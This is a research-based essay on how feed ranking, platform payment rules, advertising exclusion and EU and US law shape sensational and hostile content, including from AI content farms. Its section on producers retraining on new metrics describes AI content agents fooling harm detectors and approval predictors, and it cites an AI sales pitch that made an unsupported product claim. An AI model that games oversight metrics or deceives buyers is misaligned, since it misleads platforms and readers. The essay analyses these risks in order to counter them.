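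Most of the fall in hostility, however, came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the reader saw fewer tweets by political opponents. A content agent that learned from such a feed could keep attacking the other party as long as its posts reached readers who share its politics.

The researchers also tested a version that broke ties between tweets with the same score by choosing those without hostility to an out-group. This greatly reduced such hostility without showing readers more of their own side. A platform could choose from far more than twenty tweets and might do better still. But users rarely answer surveys about individual posts, so the platform would have to predict most of the answers.

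### Trials of reranked feeds

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the order of posts in participants' real X feeds. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. The 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, used a browser extension for ten days, which left their feeds unchanged for the first three. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. The extension then moved posts with at least four of these features lower in some participants' feeds and added more such posts to others' feeds.

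Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Both estimates are imprecise, and the 95% confidence interval for the first runs from 0.15 to 4.06. While people were using the feed, anger also fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the group that saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 in the group that saw more, but these effects had gone by the final survey.

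Whether a cleaner feed would hurt X is less certain. The 2024 version reports no significant change in time spent or in like and reshare rates. But The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people with the cleaner feed spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. A platform that sells advertising would probably care more about the lost time than the higher rate.

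Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, found a clearer downside when they hid toxic posts from users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Time spent and advertising impressions both fell. Platforms compete for users much as channels compete for viewers, so a platform that hides toxic posts when others don't could lose income to them.

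The largest trial suggests that this downside isn't inevitable. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a six-month trial around the 2024 American election, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. Two of the alternatives promoted posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also demoted insults and moral outrage. The other three added news from credible sources, posts that challenged political stereotypes, or posts likely to appeal to both parties.

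| Outcome, averaged over the five feeds | Effect |
|---|---|
| Gap between feelings towards own party and the other party | −1.5 degrees out of 100 |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of user experience | −0.038 standard deviations |

So X's ranking wasn't getting as much of these users' time as it could have. The improvement in political feelings was small, and only three of the ten outcomes the researchers had planned to examine showed a significant effect. When each feed was analyzed separately, the improvement was significant for two, the one that added news and the one that both promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage. Adding news also worsened people's reported experience of the platforms, perhaps because the news was unpleasant or displaced posts they valued.

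The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones still saw ordinary feeds there. A platform that changed its feed everywhere might see a larger effect.

### Approval across opposing groups

A feed can rank posts by how well they do with groups that usually disagree. One simple rule ranks each post by the lower of its approval rates in two such groups. In the invented example below, there are as many left-wing users as right-wing users, and the first post attacks a left-wing mayor.

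| Post | Left approves | Right approves | Average | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor let this warehouse burn | 10% | 80% | 45% | 10% |
| Toxic inferno engulfs warehouse | 42% | 42% | 42% | 42% |
| Warehouse fire out, no one hurt | 35% | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Firefighters rescue a cat | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |

The attack on the mayor ranks first by average approval but last by the lower of the two sides' approval rates. Under the second ranking, a content agent would no longer gain by pleasing one side and enraging the other. But the "toxic inferno" story would rank first, because people on both sides like dramatic stories about fires. Ranking by cross-group approval therefore removes a reason for partisan hostility but does not discourage other kinds of sensationalism.

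It can also favour trivial posts over useful ones, as with the cat. Stray and colleagues avoided this by replacing posts about political or social issues only with other posts about such issues. They used a language model to predict whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. The estimated effect of this feed was to reduce hostility between the parties, but the result was not statistically significant. The feed significantly reduced the time people spent on X, whereas the other four appeared to increase it. So far, there is better evidence for the feed that demoted outrage.

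### Producers that retrain on the new metric

These trials tested new feeds on posts that people had written for the old ones. Even 9,386 participants are too few to affect a channel's income, so no producer had a reason to change what it published. If a platform adopted one of these feeds for everyone, AI channels could start training on the new metric the same day.

Stray and colleagues expect changing what feeds reward to help, since creators would make more constructive posts if those got more views. Milli and colleagues note that engagement ranking may have a larger effect over time than they could detect in their audit, because it encourages people to write angrier posts. Both arguments are plausible, but they assume that the easiest way to score well is to write the kind of post the platform means to reward.

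Sometimes there is an easier way to score well. Piccardi and colleagues' extension demoted posts with four or more hostile features, so an agent trained on that feed could keep three and avoid demotion. If a language model predicts cross-party approval, an operator can run a similar model on fifty drafts and publish the one whose approval it overestimates most. Actual votes are harder to predict, but fake accounts can cast them. If 1,000 people in each group had rated the post about the mayor, approval from about 550 fake left-wing accounts would raise its left-wing approval rate from 10% to 42%, enough to compete for first place.

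Facebook's experience shows that a well-meant metric can still reward the same kind of content as before. The company announced that it would give more weight to "deeper" engagement, such as comments and reactions, to bring people closer together. Rathje and colleagues point out that posts about political opponents drew especially many comments and angry reactions, so the change may have promoted hostility.

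The payoff table gives a rough idea of how much evasion would make a feed's penalty ineffective. Suppose a channel loses 3 from its payoff only when the feed catches a sensational title. If the feed catches 90% of such titles, the average penalty is 2.7, and plain titles are the better choice whatever the rival does. If the agents retrain until the feed catches only half, the average penalty falls to 1.5, and the market settles with one plain channel and one sensational one. Once the feed catches fewer than a third, both channels go back to sensational titles.

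A platform can check whether producers are learning to fool its harm detector by asking people to rate a random sample of posts for harm each month and keeping those ratings out of the ranking. If the detector's harm scores fall while the human ratings don't, producers have probably learned to fool it. The platform can then retrain the detector on the posts it missed, though the agents can retrain too.

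A platform could also plan for how producers will respond to its ranking. *Performative Recommendation* (2023) models creators who put effort into altering their work to suit the ranking. The platform chooses its ranking according to what creators would publish in response, not what they publish now. It uses this to make content more varied, by giving different creators reasons to change their work in different ways. A platform that wanted less sensational content would need to predict accurately how much effort each producer needs to write better posts, and how much to write posts that only look better. For an AI channel, both may take almost no effort.

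Simulations could help with such predictions. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated users on data from X and the Chinese platform Weibo, then adjusts the feed as they respond to it. These simulated users learn to behave like real users, not to win views, so the simulation would miss most deliberate gaming. *CHASE* simulates creators who rewrite their work to suit a ranking, and researchers could replace its ranker with one that rewards cross-group approval. A ranking that failed this test would be a bad choice, but one that passed might still fail against better-trained agents, because the simulated creators in *CHASE* don't plan ahead.

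A stronger test would change the feed for a whole language or country, so that producers' income depended on it. Researchers would follow the same channels for several months, have people rate their titles, and compare them with similar channels in a market where the feed hadn't changed. If titles became calmer in the first weeks and then slowly grew more sensational while the detector's scores stayed low, the agents would have found ways to write sensational titles that the detector misses.

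## Payment rules, advertising and law

An operator who tones down titles while rivals don't loses views to them. Platforms, advertisers and lawmakers can change the incentive for many operators at once, mainly by changing what a view earns. Platforms pay creators tens of billions of dollars a year, according to *DSA Risk Assessments* by What to Fix, a non-profit that campaigns for changes to how platforms pay.

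### Whom platforms refuse to pay

Few platforms limit what people can earn from AI-generated content. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the policies and help pages of 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025. It found that 27 had rules on such content and 18 had rules on disclosing or labelling it, but only six restricted earnings from it. Medium, Pixiv and Reddit banned those earnings outright. Most of the six were communities for writing, art or music, and their rules dealt with originality and ownership rather than sensationalism.

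YouTube wasn't among the six, but it has since published more detailed rules. Under the current wording, which took effect on 16 July 2026 according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026), YouTube won't pay channels that rely on:

- generic or repetitive videos, including AI videos that look mass-produced from a template
- emotionally manipulative formulas, or shocks that seem to have no purpose except to get views
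- AI personas that pose as human experts on subjects such as health, law, finance or politics

YouTube's rule on shock comes closest to a rule against sensationalism. The previous wording covered templates and mass production but had no clause on shock that applied to channels in general. But a spokesperson told Tubefilter that the rules themselves hadn't changed (*YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"*, 2026), so the new text may not affect which channels get paid.

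A lurid but accurate video about the warehouse fire could still earn money, because YouTube accepts a cohesive story that "doesn’t rely solely on shock value". The persona rule also does not cover the "ghost creators", real actors who read AI scripts, though a reviewer could reject their channels as repetitive.

YouTube's reviewers can't watch everything, so they may concentrate on a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and its titles and thumbnails. YouTube bars an operator who loses pay on one channel from opening another to get round the penalty, and it can close all the operator's channels for trying. This makes it riskier to relaunch under a new name, provided YouTube can tell who owns the new channel.

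Enforcement figures are incomplete. Net Influencer's *YouTube Removes Major AI Slop Channels* reports that 16 of the 100 AI slop channels with the most subscribers had disappeared or lost all their videos, according to a count by the video-editing company Kapwing. Those 16 had 4.7 billion views in total and earned an estimated $9.8 million a year. The count doesn't show how many of the remaining 84 channels YouTube had stopped paying.

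Facebook's main test is whether a creator copied the content. Under Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026), creators who keep posting mostly unoriginal material can lose recommendations and pay. Adding a border or captions to someone else's video doesn't make it original. The guidelines don't mention AI or tone, so an operator who posts invented disasters would pass more easily than one who reposts true reports. In 2025, Meta removed more than 20 million accounts that impersonated large creators. It also penalised about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement in the first half of that year, according to iPhone in Canada's *Meta Launches Crackdown on Unoriginal Facebook Content* (2025). Neither figure shows how many AI channels lost pay.

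Meta has a separate rule against paying for posts that its fact-checking partners rate false, but enforcement looks weak. What to Fix's *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026) examined 290 Facebook pages that Raskrinkavanje, a Bosnian fact-checker, had each checked at least ten times. Of these, 51 had at some point been in a Facebook payment programme. Meta had invited nine to its current programme, including one with 464 fact-checks. Of the accounts that lost their pay, 84% got it back, and more than half of the suspensions ended within a month.

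A page that loses one month's pay a year gives up about 8% of its income, so false stories would be worthwhile if they raised its monthly earnings by just over 9%. This evidence comes from one fact-checker, and Meta may be stricter elsewhere. In January 2025, Meta announced that it was ending its partnerships with American fact-checkers, which removed the rule's main trigger in the United States. *As Facebook abandons fact-checking, it’s also offering bonuses for viral content* (Silverman, 2025) reports that the company was revamping its bonuses for high engagement at the same time.

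Stricter enforcement would also penalize a larger number of honest creators. Suppose 5,000 of a platform's 100,000 paid channels are AI content farms, and a detector catches 90% of the farms but wrongly flags 2% of the other channels. The platform would stop paying 4,500 farms and 1,900 honest channels, so about 30% of the penalties would be mistakes. Gao and colleagues found no platform that offered an appeal against a decision about earnings from AI content, and Medium states that its decisions are final. Nearly 30,000 users signed a petition over wrongful account suspensions at Meta, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta moves to curb AI-driven 'unoriginal' content on Facebook*. A wrong decision about one channel does much less harm to an operator with 200 channels than to someone with only one.

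### How advertisers exclude sites

Websites outside the big platforms depend on automated advertising. When someone opens a page, software offers the page's ad spaces to many advertisers, whose buying systems bid within a fraction of a second. An advertiser can give its system a list of sites not to bid on, a practice the industry calls pre-bid exclusion.

NewsGuard (2026) sells a list of AI content farms for this purpose. Software from Pangram Labs, an AI-detection company, finds news sites with a substantial share of AI-generated text, and NewsGuard's analysts then remove false positives. Advertisers can apply the list through buying platforms such as The Trade Desk.

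Automated ad buying still funds these sites because advertisers often bid for a type of viewer rather than for space on a particular site. Unless someone has excluded a site, it can receive adverts from companies that have never heard of it. Coca-Cola wasn't a Super Bowl sponsor, but in October 2025 a content farm called News 24 published a false story that the company had threatened to drop its sponsorship over the half-time performer. The page carried adverts from Expedia, AT&T and other large companies.

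Lists also lag behind the sites. NewsGuard put the growth in March 2026 at 300 to 500 new content farms a month, and each can earn money until an analyst adds it to the list. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in advertisers worrying about these farms, but any list will lag when sites are so easy to replace.

When one advertiser excludes a site, the next highest bidder gets the space. If the bids for a thousand adverts are $2, $1.60 and $1, and the top bidder drops out, the site loses only 20% of its income. That might be enough to hurt a farm that buys its traffic. In the invented figures for AutoBait, the operators kept 1 cent of the 4 cents each visitor brought in. With 20% less advertising income, they would keep only a fifth of a cent, and would need 1,120 visitors instead of 224 to recover the cost of a page. If income fell by more than 25%, they would lose money on every visitor.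 Farms that get free visitors from search engines could survive much lower prices.

NewsGuard's criteria for a content farm don't cover tone, so a sensational site with human writers stays off its list of content farms. An advertiser could try to avoid alarming pages by blocking those that contain words such as "fire" and "dead", but that would also take ad revenue from plain reports of fires. Small publishers would suffer most because they have fewer other sources of income.

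### Equal pay, bonuses and caps

A platform can also change how pay rises with views, without judging individual videos. Suppose a plain video reliably gets 10,000 views, while an extreme one gets 2,000 views 90% of the time and 60,000 views 10% of the time, for an average of 7,800. The table compares three ways of paying for these videos.

| Payment scheme | Plain video earns | Extreme video earns on average | Chance of a hit above which extreme pays better |
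|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal pay:** $2 per thousand views | $20.00 | $15.60 | 14% |
| **Bonus:** $1 per thousand views, plus $200 if a video passes 50,000 | $10.00 | $27.80 | 3% |
| **Cap:** $2 per thousand for the first 20,000 views, then nothing | $20.00 | $7.60 | 44% |

With equal pay, the operator chooses the plain video because it gets more views on average. The bonus makes the extreme video nearly three times as profitable, even though fewer people watch it. YouTube's 10-million-view threshold for Shorts channels, due in February 2027, could have a similar effect. A channel on course for 8 million would earn nothing from the pool if it carried on as before, so it would have little to lose by gambling on extreme videos.

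The payment scheme matters less when a sensational title reliably gets more views. If a sensational title got 14,000 views every time and a plain one got 10,000, the sensational title would earn 40% more under all three schemes. A cap discourages gambling on extreme view counts, but it doesn't remove the incentive to use sensational titles that consistently get more views.

Equal pay per view doesn't guarantee equal rewards for effort. Fetzer's *Attention Markets, Reward Curvature, and the Case for De-Weaponizing the Information Sphere* (2026) argues that ranking systems make the returns to effort convex, meaning that each extra unit of effort brings in more than the one before. A slightly better or louder post gets a few more early reactions, so the platform shows it to more people, who add more reactions. Because a small lead is worth a great deal, creators compete with provocation, intense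 language and constant posting.

Fetzer proposes flattening these returns by capping the largest rewards or by dividing audiences among more platforms, so that no post can reach everyone. The main evidence is a 2026 study by Yele Ma and Jasmine Yu Hao of China's 2018 cap on actors' pay in streaming series. Before the cap, platforms bid against one another for a few stars. Afterwards, in the study's model, competition shifted from buying traffic towards winning subscribers with better content. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the cap limited what platforms paid stars, not what creators earned from views. Fetzer calls the argument a conceptual note rather than finished proof, and warns that too much fragmentation could leave people without shared facts.

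A cap on pay would make some content farms unprofitable, but it would also make expensive journalism impossible to fund from views. The invented farm that made 100 videos for $300 earned $508, of which $400 came from a single hit. With the cap in the table, the hit would bring in $40 and the farm's income would fall to $148, less than the $300 it spent. The studio that spends $300 on one video could never earn more than $40 from it in advertising. A cap that rose with production costs would avoid this, but the platform would have to check what each video had cost.

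Creators could also leave. A video with 60,000 views earns $40 under the cap and $120 on a rival platform that pays $2 per thousand views with no limit. If only one platform introduced a cap, it would risk losing popular creators, good and bad, and the most sensational videos might just be watched elsewhere.

### Paying more for what AI doesn't supply

*Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) proposes a bonus for high earners that would encourage people to keep making things by hand. In the model, creators can make an item in their own style at a cost, or have AI generate one in a random style for free. AI makes too much in some styles and too little in others. Items in scarce styles have fewer rivals for their audience, so they earn more. If the platform pays a flat bonus to every item whose revenue passes a threshold, most of the money will go to scarce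 styles, and the platform won't need an AI detector.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to a simple case. Viewers are split equally between two styles, but 90% of AI output is in one of them. Making an item by hand costs as much as a creator would earn from it if supply matched demand. The bonus is 41% of that amount and goes to items that earn at least 1.5 times that amount.

| | No bonus | Bonus |
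|---|---|---|
| Items made by hand | 5% | 14% |
| Items in the scarce style | 14% | 22% |
| Engagement, compared with the best possible | 92% | 96% |
| Profit if the platform keeps 45% of revenue, per $100 of best possible revenue | $41 | $38 |

Viewers get a better mix, but the platform in this example loses money. It would have to keep more than about 64% of revenue for even a small bonus to pay for itself. Chaimanowong argues that the scheme can raise a platform's profit, which may be true with other costs and audiences. But a platform with YouTube's revenue shares might not choose it in this example.

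The model also leaves out sensationalism, since its items differ in style but not in how extreme they are. On a real platform, anyone who gambled on a lurid title and won would get the same bonus, as in the second row of the payment table. Using a threshold bonus to protect human work may therefore make sensationalism more profitable, while capping pay to discourage gambling may make human work harder to fund.

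### Duties under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act puts special duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public health and people's well-being. Article 35 requires platforms to reduce these risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing their ranking and advertising systems. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

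These duties can apply to lurid true stories, but only when they form a pattern, so a single frightening title isn't a breach. If a payment scheme encouraged thousands of alarming posts that seriously harmed public debate or mental health, the platform would have to assess and reduce that risk. A content farm's own website would have no such duty because it has far too few users.

Platforms have said little about these risks. What to Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* (2026) rated seven platforms' latest risk assessments on how well they covered payments to creators. The scores ranged from 1 out of 20 for LinkedIn to 7 for X. What to Fix chose the criteria itself, and a poor report doesn't prove that a platform has done nothing. But outsiders can't judge measures that a platform doesn't disclose. Article 34 also lists freedom of expression among the rights that platforms must consider,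 so a platform that stopped paying for every alarming report would have to assess the harm to expression too.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the output in a form that software can detect. Those who publish deepfakes must disclose that AI made or altered them. The same applies to AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks, so their deadline depends on that amendment.

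Labelling doesn't lower the reward for a lurid true story compared with a plain one. Suppose the vivid post about the fire gets 50 clicks per thousand impressions and the plain one gets 40. If an AI label reduces each post's clicks by 10%, the vivid post still gets more, 45 to 36. A sensational newspaper with a human editor may not need to label its text at all. China's rules go further and, as Gao and colleagues note, require labels on all AI-generated content in public online spaces, but they have the same limitation.

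The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer-protection measure the Commission has been preparing, isn't yet law. In its 2025 consultation, the Commission asked about manipulative interface design, addictive features, unfair personalisation and influencer marketing. Rules on those subjects might limit autoplay or endless feeds and so reduce the viewing time that channels compete for. They would be less likely to affect how channels word their titles.

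### Deception law in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices about a product. The watch-case pitch in El and Zou's experiment praised silicone that the product description never mentioned. If that claim was false, the pitch could easily count as deceptive, and it would make no difference that an AI wrote it or that nobody told the AI to lie.

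The law can also apply to clickbait that sells something. The FTC considers an advert deceptive if it misleads people into the first click, even if the next page is accurate. In 2011, it sued operators of fake news sites that were really adverts for acai-berry weight-loss products. A content farm that sells only advertising space is much harder to act against, because a false story about a fire, for example, isn't a claim about a product. The First Amendment also protects much false speech about public affairs, and it protects true stories with lurid titles even more strongly.

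Lawmakers could avoid judging what people publish by regulating how platforms pay. A ban on bonuses for passing a view threshold, for instance, would apply equally to true, false, plain and lurid posts. Platforms would probably still challenge it in American courts, since the Supreme Court treated the curation of feeds as protected expression in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). If the ban survived, it would cover every domestic platform, so creators couldn't escape it by moving from one to another. The ban would remove the extra reward for gambling on a hit, but not the reward for a lurid title that reliably gets more views.
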